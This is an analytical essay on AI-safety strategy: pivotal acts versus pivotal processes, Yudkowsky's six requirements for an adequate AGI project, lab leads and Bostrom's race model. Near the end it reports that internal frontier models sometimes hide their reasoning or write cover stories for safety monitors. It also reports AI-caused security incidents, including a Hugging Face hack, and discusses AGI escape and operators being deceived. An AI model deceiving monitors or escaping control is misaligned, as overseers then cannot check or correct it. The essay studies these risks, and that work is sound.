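In the best case Yudkowsky could imagine, only a few groups would have AGI for between three months and two years. During that time, they could still agree not to push it to a level at which it destroys the world. After that, too many others would have it. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so projects with fewer and fewer resources can do what only the leader could do before. If all the large companies held back together, they would only delay this.

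A reader of an essay by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch asked why a project with a safe AGI would need to stop its rivals. The reader suggested that the project could instead use its AGI to protect people, for instance by producing vaccines if somebody's AI released a virus. It could also threaten to shut down any AI that attacked, and grow faster than its competitors by peaceful means. These alternatives assume that defence is not much harder than attack. The reader later conceded that less cautious projects might still overtake the careful one.

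Critch accepted that an unsafe AGI would probably follow if the world let the other projects carry on. But he argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that planning to shut them down makes the race worse. People change jobs and talk, so competitors can learn that a laboratory is willing to destroy their hardware. They then have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, and they take more risks to build AGI first.

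Critch argued that the plan would also damage the laboratory that adopted it. The laboratory would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile stance toward the rest of the world, and such people would find it hard to work with other institutions. As the team grew, its members would start to suspect one another of disloyalty. In a second essay, he added that an executive would have to wonder whether such employees might leave with the AGI on a thumb drive and use it for their own idea of the greater good. If the team did gain a powerful technology, its members would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

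One reply was that Critch had described the difficulties of acting alone without showing that they were greater than those of getting the major governments to act together. That is a fair criticism of the comparison. But the harm he described begins years before anyone has an AGI to use, because the plan makes rivals hurry and so shortens the careful project's lead, the scarcest resource it relies on.

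### Persuasion and law will not stop them in time

Critch thought that supporters of pivotal acts wrongly assumed the laboratory must do everything itself. Before it has AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible, and those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

A commenter replied that the people he was criticising were just much more pessimistic and had not made a logical mistake. They pictured a world in which most organisations don't worry about AGI. The commenter wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan", so telling them that this is the United Nations' job is no use if they can't make the United Nations care.

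Another reader suggested that the two approaches trade off, so a plan with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa. Someone who could build an all-powerful aligned AI in a basement would need no political ability, and a ruler with unlimited political power would need no technical ability. Any realistic plan needs some of both. On this view, MIRI shifted from relying on technical ability to relying on political ability when it later decided to seek an international halt.

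In June 2022 Critch worked out his alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He agreed that humanity needs to change course and objected only to relying on a single person, institution or AI for the whole change. His example was an "AI immune system", in which computers everywhere become far more secure and a network of devices can physically disable any that appear to be running a rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each put part of it in place. He argued that a pivotal process would be safer, because the world would change piece by piece, and more practical, because nobody would have to fear a sudden move by one laboratory, though he did not predict that humanity would manage it.

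Yudkowsky suspected that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether the people in charge would stay friendly to the citizens. Another reader wondered what a system based in the United States would do about a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia.

Dividing the work among many actors doesn't remove the need to use force against those who refuse, but it changes who decides to use it. States that have publicly agreed on rules have a better claim to enforce them than a company acting on its own judgement.

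Bensinger welcomed pivotal processes as an addition but did not want people to treat pivotal acts as unmentionable. He pointed out that "safer" can mean either less likely to cause a bad outcome or less likely to be followed by one. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration restricted testing, which reduced the harm that bad tests could cause, but the lack of tests did far more harm. Similarly, a project that refuses to act won't destroy the world itself, but somebody else may.

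In a discussion of what "pivotal act" means, one critic objected to looking for a decisive event at all. The critic pointed out that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by adding layers of defence and keeping failures from spreading, rather than with one strong intervention. Heroic firefighters may save the plant on a bad day, but most of its safety comes from elsewhere. The critic also expected ordinary incentives to help make AI safe, since aligned systems may perform and sell better.

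Bensinger replied that nobody can use a general rule about complex systems to determine whether AGI is an exception to it, and that people who rely on the rule too heavily will die if it is. This is true, but it doesn't show that AGI is an exception. Arbital's definition also makes gradual progress easy to overlook. Forty separate improvements of one percentage point each could together do as much good as a pivotal act, though none of them would qualify as one.

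### A limited AGI could stop them, and nothing weaker could

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote, "There are no pivotal weak acts," in a passage that Critch quotes. He was rejecting the hope, which many people share, that an AI too weak to be dangerous could still do something decisive.

He argues, roughly, that if an AI is safe because it is weak, it can't do much that people could not have worked out for themselves. Such an AI would not be enough for the job, because people can't do it today against opponents of about the same ability. The job therefore needs a system that can find courses of action its makers would not have found. That system is too capable to be safe through weakness, so it is safe only if its makers have designed it well, just as a reactor core stays safe only while its operators keep it within the right conditions.

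It is easy to build an AI that is safe and useless. Arbital's examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. Yudkowsky's example was a language model that posts well-informed arguments on social media to improve public debate. He thought it might be pleasant to have but would not prevent a careless company from destroying the world six months later.

The Riemann proof is some evidence against one step of this argument. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, so a system can find what its users could not and still do no apparent harm. Perhaps AIs don't simply range from weak to dangerous, and one can be far beyond people in one field while remaining manageable in others. But stopping rival projects, unlike proving a theorem, means acting in the world against people who would resist, and the proof is no evidence that a safe system could do that.

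Yudkowsky used the example "melt all GPUs", meaning the chips that developers use to train and run AI, to indicate how much power a pivotal act would need. He believed that every act strong enough was too extreme for politicians, or possibly even his own allies, to discuss, so he chose one that he could honestly say he was not proposing. He called it a mild overestimate of the power required. He also thought it a poor choice in practice, because the AGI would have to cope with the complicated world outside the laboratory and its makers would have to get too many details right. He had a different act in mind, for which the AGI would be easier to align, but he did not name it.

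Critch had met people who took the phrase literally and told him that a laboratory should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI. Some backed down when he pressed them, but at least a dozen were serious about using force against other laboratories. He worried that joking about such plans would frighten people who couldn't tell it was a joke.

Anyone with a method for aligning AI can ask whether it would work on a system powerful enough to perform a pivotal act, and Yudkowsky thought that many clever proposals fail this test. But the plan also depends on there being at least one suitable act, and outsiders have no way to judge whether an unnamed act is both strong enough to work and simple enough that an AI could be aligned to do it. Bensinger did describe a much less destructive candidate, in which thousands of fast-thinking copies of capable people could monitor AGI projects around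 the world and intervene only where one became dangerous. However, this requires an AGI that can copy human minds accurately, which would itself be difficult to build.

Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that no weak system could carry out a pivotal act, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He thought no single actor should try to bring about the whole change, because doing so would require a dangerously powerful system.

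### A limited AGI is easier to align

Vanessa Kosoy doubted the case for limited tasks because "undesirable side effects" might be harder to define than what people want. Her objection led to a longer exchange under Yudkowsky's post on adequate projects. Bensinger conceded that a limited task might be the harder target, but he still favored it, mainly because of time. He didn't think anyone could get coherent extrapolated volition running within a few months or years of learning to build AGI, and he thought somebody else would have destroyed the world by then. He also thought that a 95 percent correct attempt at coherent extrapolated volition could go wrong in far worse ways, including enormous suffering, than a 95 percent correct attempt at a narrow task.

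Kosoy hoped to do most of the alignment work before AGI existed. Researchers could assume an algorithm with certain properties, work out how to align anything built from it, and apply the answer once they had the real algorithm. She admitted that this might fail for deep learning, the method behind current AI, because nobody understands well enough what it does. Unlike Bensinger's route, which is meant for people who have run out of time, hers needs a long period of theory before AGI.

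Bensinger also suggested that developers might keep a task limited, without first defining human values, by restricting what the AGI thinks about. For example, it might consider only the contents of a five-cubic-foot space, where it would build a machine the operators wanted.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that a system working very hard on one small region and ignoring the rest would still affect its surroundings, and might release as much heat as a nuclear weapon. Bensinger agreed that this would be frightening if the system were as intelligent as physics allows. He was imagining one that was only slightly superhuman, perhaps in Antarctica or on the Moon, with people watching for dangerous waste. He argued that a system that never thinks about people has no reason to design its waste to get past their precautions, and that people would have a better chance of switching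 it off. He had a hunch that being able to limit what a system thinks about in this way would take humanity most of the way to safety, but he did not know what research would make it possible.

Williams recalls that in 2014, long before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Bostrom used it to show how a harmless request can end badly. In his example, an AI told to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. Claude later helped to prove it without doing anything of the kind. This is modest evidence that a powerful system can do a narrow job without going beyond it, although checking a proof is much easier than checking what an AGI has done to the world.

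### The operators would use it well and then stop

A commenter, Mitchell Porter, restated the plan more plainly. The first organisation to achieve AGI takes over the world and sets up a benevolent interim regime with a monopoly on AGI. The regime makes no deadly mistakes and eventually works out what to do with its power. Porter preferred to solve the theory of coherent extrapolated volition before AGI arrives and spread the solution widely, so that whoever gets there first already knows what to do. He admitted that his own scenario was also utopian, since it requires flawed people to work everything out in advance.

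Bensinger answered that the limited system would only be used to make time to build a fully aligned one. But even a limited AGI that reliably carries out its operators' first task will probably carry out their second, and the pivotal act itself may leave them with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Only the operators' own restraint, and rules such as a veto over the AGI's use, would make them stop.

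Critch agreed that humanity should be able to disable hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet. But he did not want AGI developers to be the ones planning it, because invading other people's property is threatening enough without an AGI, and the AGI might be deceiving its operators.

Critch originally wrote of "legitimate" regulation. A reader objected that the word blurs different complaints. Calling a Covid test "not legitimate", for example, leaves unclear whether the test doesn't work or lacks official approval. Critch agreed and changed the wording to a broader base of "consensual actors". This is clearer because a laboratory that shuts down its rivals by force has not obtained their consent, however good its reasons.

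A friendly government might not help much either. Another commenter argued that a small country could not shelter such a project. The country would face severe legal and diplomatic pressure after the project destroyed so much foreign property, and any major power would be tempted to seize the AGI and the team.

Even if the act succeeds and the operators behave well, they still need a plan for the time they have gained. Bensinger accepted that a delay of a few years could be pivotal, but only if combined with a way of turning those years into a lasting good outcome. For example, six years would be enough if a second plan were certain to work provided humanity survived for six years after AGI arrived.

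A writer on LessWrong argues that the winners might get much less time than they expect, because pressure can also come from inside the project. In one of the writer's scenarios, the UN Security Council authorises a man called Dave to launch an AI that permanently shuts down every unauthorised project. For reasons internal to the project, a more powerful AI with goals of its own must follow very soon. People have to choose those goals in a hurry, and one popular proposal has an unnoticed flaw. If that proposal is chosen, people live long and happy lives, but humanity dies out within a few dozen generations and no one minds.

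Wentworth objected that an act is not pivotal unless it buys ample time. Another reader pointed out that Arbital's definition requires only a drastic improvement in the odds, which Dave's AI would provide. Under either definition, if the time after the act may be short, a careful project has to do much of its thinking about long-run goals beforehand, which is close to what Porter had recommended.

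## Yudkowsky's six requirements for an adequate project

MIRI's 2017 chain of reasoning relied on an "operationally adequate project", and MIRI promised to explain later what would make a project adequate. Yudkowsky had already written an answer that November. He had sometimes complained that there was no AGI project worth joining for a researcher who wanted to serve the common good, and an AI researcher had asked him what a good one would be like. MIRI published his reply almost unchanged in May 2022, after several failed attempts to revise it.

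Yudkowsky named six requirements: trustworthy command, research closure, operational security, commitment to the common good, alignment mindset, and enough resources to stay ahead. The researcher had asked what minimal, adequate and good performance on each would look like. Yudkowsky thought mainly in terms of adequate and not adequate, but he described four levels, which he called token, improving, adequate and excellent.

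### The dangerous year

Most of the standards follow from a forecast about timing. Yudkowsky expected the leading project to spend at least a year with an AGI that it could not yet align well enough to perform a pivotal act. During that time, anyone who controlled the code could remove the safeguards, trade transparency for capability, run the system at full power and destroy the world.

Suppose a careful project reaches this point in January and needs another year to finish aligning its AGI. A rival eight months behind gets there in September and, if less careful, can run its system at full power immediately. The careful project therefore needs a lead longer than the time it spends on alignment. Yudkowsky asked for a lead of more than a year in his summary, and two years in his definition of adequate resources. He didn't explain the additional year, but a project with a lead of exactly one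 year has no spare time if the alignment work overruns or a rival speeds up.

If someone steals the code, the project loses its lead. Yudkowsky thought that a leak to the wider world during that year would automatically end in catastrophe. A leak to several governments would very probably do the same, because at least one would fail to work through the arguments about alignment correctly, and each would fear the others. Even leaked ideas could be fatal. He guessed that someone who learned the key ideas and design lessons could build an unaligned AGI with a tenth of the labour and in less time.

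Yudkowsky called this his main scenario and gave no calculation for the year. A three-month lead would be enough if aligning the system took two months, but if it took fifteen years, probably no project could stay ahead long enough.

### Command, closure and security

Trustworthy command means that the right people have both legal and practical control of the project's intellectual property, which for Yudkowsky includes a running AGI. At the token level, the people in control at least don't oppose aligning AGI or want to put one in every household. Yudkowsky thought Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, might fail even this test, because Page expected AGI to be friendly automatically. He had a similar worry about Elon Musk, who in late 2015 apparently wanted to publish the code of superhuman AI. Musk sat on OpenAI's board until February 2018.

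At the adequate level, every board member understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is. The board also accepts that the technical leaders may keep a way to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decides to publish the AGI, because a single vote to publish during the dangerous year would undo everything else the project had done right.

Research closure is an organisation's ability to keep its discoveries from spreading, even internally. Where closure is only token, researchers may keep a discovery to themselves, but a colleague will object that somebody else will publish the same idea in six months, and will suspect them of arrogance for thinking otherwise. At the next level, a closed group works inside a more open organisation. Closure is adequate when everyone on the project agrees with it and people learn only what their own work requires. Yudkowsky considered this essential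 because he expected safe designs to be slower than unsafe ones, so a careful project that shared its ideas would soon fall behind.

One reader of the document warned that closure could lead to groupthink and, like Wei Dai, that it could shut out people who might notice a mistake. Another pointed out that researchers can resign and take what they know to a competitor, or start one. Yudkowsky's standards do little about this, since former employees would remember which approach worked even if good security had kept them from copying files.

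Operational security is protection against theft. At Yudkowsky's token level, random people can't wander through the building, and at the next level, your little brother can't steal the code. At the adequate level, major governments can't take the code unnoticed without an unusual effort, all staff go through screening like that for a government security clearance, and the AGI runs in a guarded room with no outside network connection. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* has a comparable five-level scale for protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers someone would need to copy to run the model. The fourth level should stop most standard operations by the most capable state hackers, and the fifth should stop most of their top-priority operations. Yudkowsky's adequate level is close to RAND's fourth.

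A commenter who knew something about security clearances doubted that they test whether people can keep a secret, since they mostly filter out likely spies, thrill-seekers and habitual rule-breakers. He suggested testing this directly by having management offer an employee in one section a bonus for getting confidential information out of another. The best result is that the other section reports him, and the worst is that he collects the bonus.

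Excellent security would be military-grade, but Yudkowsky thought that seeking it would probably backfire. An organisation able to provide it could also take control of the project, and he didn't expect its leaders to meet his standards for command or motive. He had the same worry about government protection in general. If Iceland suddenly understood the danger and sheltered a project, he would count that as excellent command, but he wrote that trying to arrange this would probably make the world less safe.

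### Motive and the operators' veto

At the token level of commitment to the common good, the project's leaders don't talk openly about how nice it would be to be dictator, and they make vague remarks about democracy and everyone getting a share. At the next level, they would release a cure for cancer if they had one and could do so safely. An adequate project explicitly commits to something like coherent extrapolated volition in the long run. In the short run, it shows real moral humility. Its members don't act on every idea that seems good to them, and their first priority is to avoid doing harm themselves.

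This is a lot to ask of people whose immediate job is to stop other projects from destroying the world. Yudkowsky asked for it because he expected the same people to control every later use of AGI.

Yudkowsky assumes that the first aligned AGI will be weak. Its makers will have given up so much capability for transparency that it can't defend anyone against a true superintelligence, and they will need a major continuing effort just to operate it safely. They therefore have to prevent anyone else from building a superintelligence. But the AGI is also too limited to watch other projects unobtrusively while leaving them free to do useful work. If the operators want more done with AGI, running each job as another task on the original machine is far simpler and safer than letting other projects have their own. Even if other projects do get AGI, some central authority must monitor them closely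 and be able to stop them.

Either way, doctors would need one group's permission to upload dying patients, and scientists would need it to make people more intelligent. Anyone who wanted to build a more stable AGI to carry out humanity's extrapolated volition would need it too. Yudkowsky's worst example was a universe in which 99.9 percent of thinking beings have no civil rights because someone on Earth once decided that computer emulations of people aren't real people. He thought this might be much worse than extinction. In his view, a vote wouldn't make it legitimate, since almost everyone affected couldn't take part.

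Mitchell Porter, who wanted to work out humanity's extrapolated volition before AGI arrived, doubted that the arrangement would last. He thought the operators would be strongly tempted to use their AGI for things unrelated to safety, and that controlling one kind of hardware wouldn't work forever because people can compute in other ways. Bensinger agreed that a group inclined to give in to such temptations would probably fail. That makes the choice of people even more important, and Yudkowsky offered no procedure for replacing them if they turned out to be a bad choice.

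### Alignment mindset

Yudkowsky regarded alignment mindset as the hardest requirement to meet. In a project at the token level, some leaders vaguely understand that an AI won't automatically do what the boss wants, and they have hired technical people who are at least pretending to work on the problem. In a project at the next level, the safety group's results are "neither obvious nor wrong", and the leaders expect alignment to take some extra effort.

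The people running an adequate project have realised that building an AGI is mostly a matter of aligning it. Everyone involved expects the work to be terribly hard and dangerous. The technical leader has already shown that they can invent deep new safety measures, and has enough authority to insist on them no matter what the project must give up. As in MIRI's seventh link, the team keeps checking the assumptions behind its safety case.

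A company can't simply hire such a leader. Yudkowsky compared this to a paradox described by the programmer and investor Paul Graham, in which a company without good taste in design can't tell which designers have it. Leaders with only ordinary caution may be unable to distinguish a deep thinker about alignment from a confident manager who makes empty statements about risk, and they tend not to notice what they are missing. Written instructions wouldn't solve this, because some of the ideas in them would be wrong, and somebody would have to notice before the disaster and think of something better.

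He concluded that, in the world of 2017, getting this requirement right essentially meant trusting either him or Nate Soares. He made a partial exception for Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, whose plan for AGI was a complete account with assumptions that other people could examine. Yudkowsky thought the plan was far too expensive and had other serious flaws, but he wouldn't rule out a project with Christiano in charge of the technical work. He recommended that anyone determined to proceed without any of the three start with a brilliant computer security researcher rather than a brilliant machine learning researcher.

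### Resources, and what happens when projects merge

The last requirement covers the computing power, talent and private insights that a project needs to keep its lead. A project has token resources if donors and good researchers find it credible enough to join. Its resources are improving if it can compete with a laboratory like Facebook's and get a year ahead on some unusual goal, as long as DeepMind's Demis Hassabis doesn't decide to pursue that goal first. With adequate resources, it can finish things two years before anyone else, and competitors might not catch up even if they tried.

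Yudkowsky guessed that the US National Security Agency would reach the improving level if it entered the field. A commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that the agency is good at jobs like breaking into a particular router because even a manager with no technical knowledge can see whether it worked. He thought that in open-ended research he could pass off flailing as a breakthrough while barely knowing how to use the software. If he was right, the agency would face Graham's paradox, and money and secrecy would not help it much because it couldn't judge its own researchers.

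Yudkowsky argued that two half-adequate projects could not merge into one with adequate secrecy and security. Merging combines their computers and researchers, but it leaves the merged project with the weaker partner's standard on both. If one project screens all its staff and the other relies on confidentiality agreements, the merged project includes unscreened staff. If one is fully closed and the other has only a closed group inside an open organisation, the merged project also has only a closed group inside an open organisation.

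A project with excellent resources would be the one that much of the research community thinks good people should join, and its major competitors would lack either the money or the talent to match it. Yudkowsky added a further level, "unrealistic", for this requirement only. At that level, a single global project would have vastly more computing power and researchers than anyone else, and something would keep competitors from arising. The project could choose transparency over capability every time and take ten or more extra years to get alignment right. Yudkowsky thought nobody could create such a project with trustworthy leaders, so nobody should try. A failed attempt would leave a powerful competitor building unaligned AGI, and a successful one might put an aligned AGI under rulers who caused immense suffering with it.

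### The verdicts of 2017

No existing project met the requirements. DeepMind was the obvious candidate on resources because it had many excellent researchers and tools it had not shared. As Yudkowsky understood it, Hassabis had been deliberately trying to build an adequate lead until Musk started a fashion for openness and an arms race. DeepMind would also have had to give control of the work to a closed group with trustworthy command, adequate security and a real alignment mindset. Yudkowsky thought that if DeepMind did all that, it "might be possible to save the Earth".

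Even then, the project would only begin to rise from the bottom of what he called the logistic success curve. On this S-shaped curve, improvements near the bottom barely raise the chance of success, so a project that fixed only its security would gain almost nothing.

Yudkowsky placed OpenAI further behind DeepMind on several requirements. He thought its safety research was significantly better than DeepMind's, but that none of it would apply to a serious AGI. In his view, both companies had a long way to go on the common good, and neither was "out of the basement" on alignment mindset. If he had a lot of money and wanted a serious contender to come out of OpenAI, he would start by founding a separate organisation with the researchers who could pass screening. Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded a separate company, Anthropic, in 2021, but it did not follow Yudkowsky's specification.

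When the document came out in 2022, Bensinger still knew of no project anywhere near adequate on all six requirements. He also doubted that a secret one existed, since the people running an adequate project would usually want to announce it so that others would join rather than compete.

### The leading companies in 2025 and 2026

No lead that outsiders can now see is anywhere near two years. The clearest evidence comes from 3-SAT, the problem in theoretical computer science of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of simple conditions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999 held that every method of solving 3-SAT takes exponentially longer as the number of variables grows. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced on October 26, 2026 that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic published its own refutation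 the next day. According to *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the central method on October 16 without human input, independently of OpenAI. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) noted that many other results about how hard problems are to solve had depended on the hypothesis.

So two companies' models overturned a 27-year-old hypothesis at about the same time, without either company needing to steal from the other. The gap between the companies in this kind of research was probably only weeks. Their public products are also close. Both released flagship models in November 2026, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's first and OpenAI's second. The best models that anyone can download come from Chinese developers and are some months behind. If that gap held, anyone could download a comparable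 system before a careful project had finished its dangerous year.

A larger private lead is still possible. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, so comparisons between products may miss a great deal. The 3-SAT result is more informative because both sides used internal models, but it covers only one problem in one field.

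Outsiders can't tell whether any company has reached Yudkowsky's adequate level of security, because a government that steals weights unnoticed leaves no public evidence. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) lists better protection of the model's weights among the reasons, along with alignment. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that, according to Amodei, no particular incident prompted the decision. Even so, the delay suggests that Anthropic didn't consider its existing protection good enough for the next model.

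Yudkowsky's security standards were mainly meant to stop people from stealing the AI. Companies now also have to worry about what the AI itself does to computer systems. In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, published in September, Mills (2026) treated the number of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that the companies had trouble controlling their systems. Mills later wrote that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety failures, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Keeping the AI in a room without a network connection would help against both threats, but it would also stop a company from using the AI for most of the work that makes it valuable.

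The best-documented worry about command is that executives will choose profit over safety. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and some of those with direct knowledge had this fear. Mills also reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

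Anthropic's behaviour that month supported both views. It raised $81 billion in a record stock market debut on November 19, which gave it many new owners who expect a return. Eleven days later it announced the training delay, which Amodei said he could extend if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A costly delay is better evidence of good motives than a mission statement. But six weeks is about a ninth of the year that Yudkowsky thought a careful project would need, and Anthropic can easily cancel the delay.

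Outside authorities can also interfere with command. *AI 157: Burn the Boats*, a newsletter from early 2026, noted that the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic, and cited Soares's remark that survival also requires that no one stops you from saving the world. A company under such a threat seems very far from Yudkowsky's "excellent" level of command, at which no local authority can undo a project's safety measures.

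Alignment mindset is the requirement on which the companies and Yudkowsky disagree most about the facts. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned against "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. By September he was more worried, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still held that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. This position is well above the token level but short of the adequate one, at which everyone expects alignment to be terribly hard. That standard, however, assumes that Yudkowsky is right about the difficulty.

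A less disputed test is whether a company keeps checking its safety assumptions. Developers have relied on models to write out their reasoning so that monitors can catch dangerous plans. According to the people who spoke to Mills, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the monitors. Somebody inside the companies evidently did the checking Yudkowsky wanted and found the assumption weakening. An adequate project would then stop relying on that assumption, but the public evidence doesn't show whether either company has.

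### Is the list any use?

One reader of the 2022 post agreed that no AI company was ready to deploy AGI safely but wanted to know which improvements were tractable. The reader complained that Yudkowsky repeatedly described something desirable and then explained that trying to get it would make things worse. This is a fair complaint about the list as a plan, but the list works better as a diagnosis, since a company can have far too little security whether or not anyone knows how to provide enough.

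Amodei's strategy for Anthropic does not depend on an adequate project in Yudkowsky's sense. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company develops and publishes safety methods, and its rivals adopt them because employees and customers prefer responsible companies. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which good practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. The strategy doesn't require a two-year lead, but Amodei admits that it works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. If Yudkowsky was right about the dangerous year, the strategy also has a serious gap, because one company that ignores the good practices could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

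The more personal objection is that the list depends on its author's judgement. If people without deep understanding can't recognise it in others, they can't check whether Yudkowsky and Soares have it. MIRI's record doesn't settle the question, since by the end of 2020 both men had lost hope in their main research effort. They may still be right that other people's solutions won't work, but outsiders would need some evidence besides their word. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no clear instructions for improving a project's mindset that didn't depend on particular people.

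Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They could check many of the other requirements, such as who can reach the weights or whether managers overrule the safety staff. They would also know the company's secrets, so under Yudkowsky's rule about mergers they would need the same screening as everyone else. Judging alignment mindset would be harder, because whoever appoints the evaluators has to know which of them can recognise it.

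## How large a lead caution requires: Bostrom's analysis and the race model

Yudkowsky wanted a careful project to be one to two years ahead, but he gave no calculation. Bostrom had already studied leads more closely in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2013, he, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman had built a small mathematical model of how much caution a lead allows. Winning and being careful may require leads of very different lengths.

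### When a lead becomes decisive

In Bostrom's analysis, the outcome depends on how the gap between projects compares with the length of the takeoff. Suppose the leader is four months ahead. If takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader has a superintelligence more than three months before its rival's AI reaches human level. If takeoff lasts ten years, four months is only about 3 percent of that time, so both projects have strong AI for most of the decade and neither is ever helpless against the other.

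Gaps of this size have occurred before. Bostrom compared when the United States and the Soviet Union first acquired six strategic technologies. The second country lagged by about 49 months with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads. Half of these gaps would be too short for a project that needs a year to align its AGI.

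Spies and published research often helped the followers. AI may be more like a mathematical discovery, which requires no new factories and is easier to hide. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, but academics had rediscovered both by 1978.

If takeoff lasts months or a few years, the gap between the leader and the follower can widen. Bostrom's example is a one-year takeoff in which the leader starts six months ahead. The leader's AI takes nine months to get from human level to what he calls the crossover, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than people do. It then takes three more months to become a strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover.

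Bostrom defined the speed of improvement as the effort going into making a system smarter divided by the system's resistance to improvement. In one illustration, people supply constant effort, and capability doubles every 18 months. At the crossover, the AI's own effort equals theirs, and it keeps growing as the AI improves. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the AI is a thousand times more capable within 18 months of the crossover. By the same equation, a rival six months behind would then have just under four times its crossover capability, and a rival one month behind would have about 25 times. Bostrom didn't offer the curve as a forecast, and this comparison assumes that the rivals learn nothing from the leader.

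Rivals might learn a lot by watching the leader closely, but Bostrom thought a rival could still need many months to switch to a better method. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader objected that a rival with a copy of the code could simply run it. Another replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own method would lose, and that the code might not suit its computers.

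A project with a decisive advantage may also choose not to use it. Between 1945 and 1949, the United States may have been able to stop the Soviet Union from building an atomic bomb by launching or threatening a nuclear attack. Bertrand Russell was among those who favoured this, but the government did neither. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be less likely than a human group to hold back.

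### Collaboration and the common good principle

Fear of losing a race changes how people work, even when there is no real competitor. The Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because they wrongly believed Germany might be close to one. States racing for superintelligence might even attack each other. A country that expects to lose may try a desperate strike, and the leader may strike first to prevent it. Conflict between companies would be much less destructive, but Bostrom thought a race between them could be almost as bad overall, because most of the expected harm comes from skipped precautions.

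Bostrom therefore wanted developers to collaborate. Partners have less reason to hurry and are more willing to tell each other what they learn about controlling AI. They would probably also share the gains more widely. He thought fairness required wide sharing, because anyone who builds a superintelligence endangers everyone on Earth, including people who never agreed to the risk.

Bostrom thought self-interest usually supported the same conclusion. If the observable universe is otherwise uninhabited, it contains more than one galaxy for every living person. Most people would prefer a guaranteed galaxy to a one-in-a-billion chance of owning a billion of them. The argument doesn't work for people who mainly want to be richer than everyone else, or for utilitarians who think a billion galaxies could hold a billion times as many happy lives.

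Agreeing to share the gains is easiest early on, while nobody knows who will win. But at that stage few people take superintelligence seriously enough to sign an agreement, and a joint effort might speed up AI before anyone could control it. As a compromise, Bostrom proposed a moral norm he called the common good principle, under which anyone who develops superintelligence should do so only for everyone's benefit, guided by ethical ideals that many people hold.

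A company could adopt the principle by promising to distribute all profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year, to humanity as a whole. Hardly any company expects to reach that threshold, so the promise is easy to make and is weak evidence of what a company would do if it got there. Bostrom acknowledged that the principle would eventually need to become specific requirements that outsiders could verify.

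### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formally models how leads and hostility between teams affect caution. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

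A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the first is ahead in capability by Δ. The second can win only by cutting its safety below s₁ − Δ, where s₁ is the leader's safety. Its AI would then work with a probability just under s₁ − Δ, so that is also its expected payoff. If it accepts second place, the leader's AI works with probability s₁, and the second team expects s₁(1 − e). It has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

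s₁(1 − e) ≥ s₁ − Δ, or more simply, s₁ ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible while still winning, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1.

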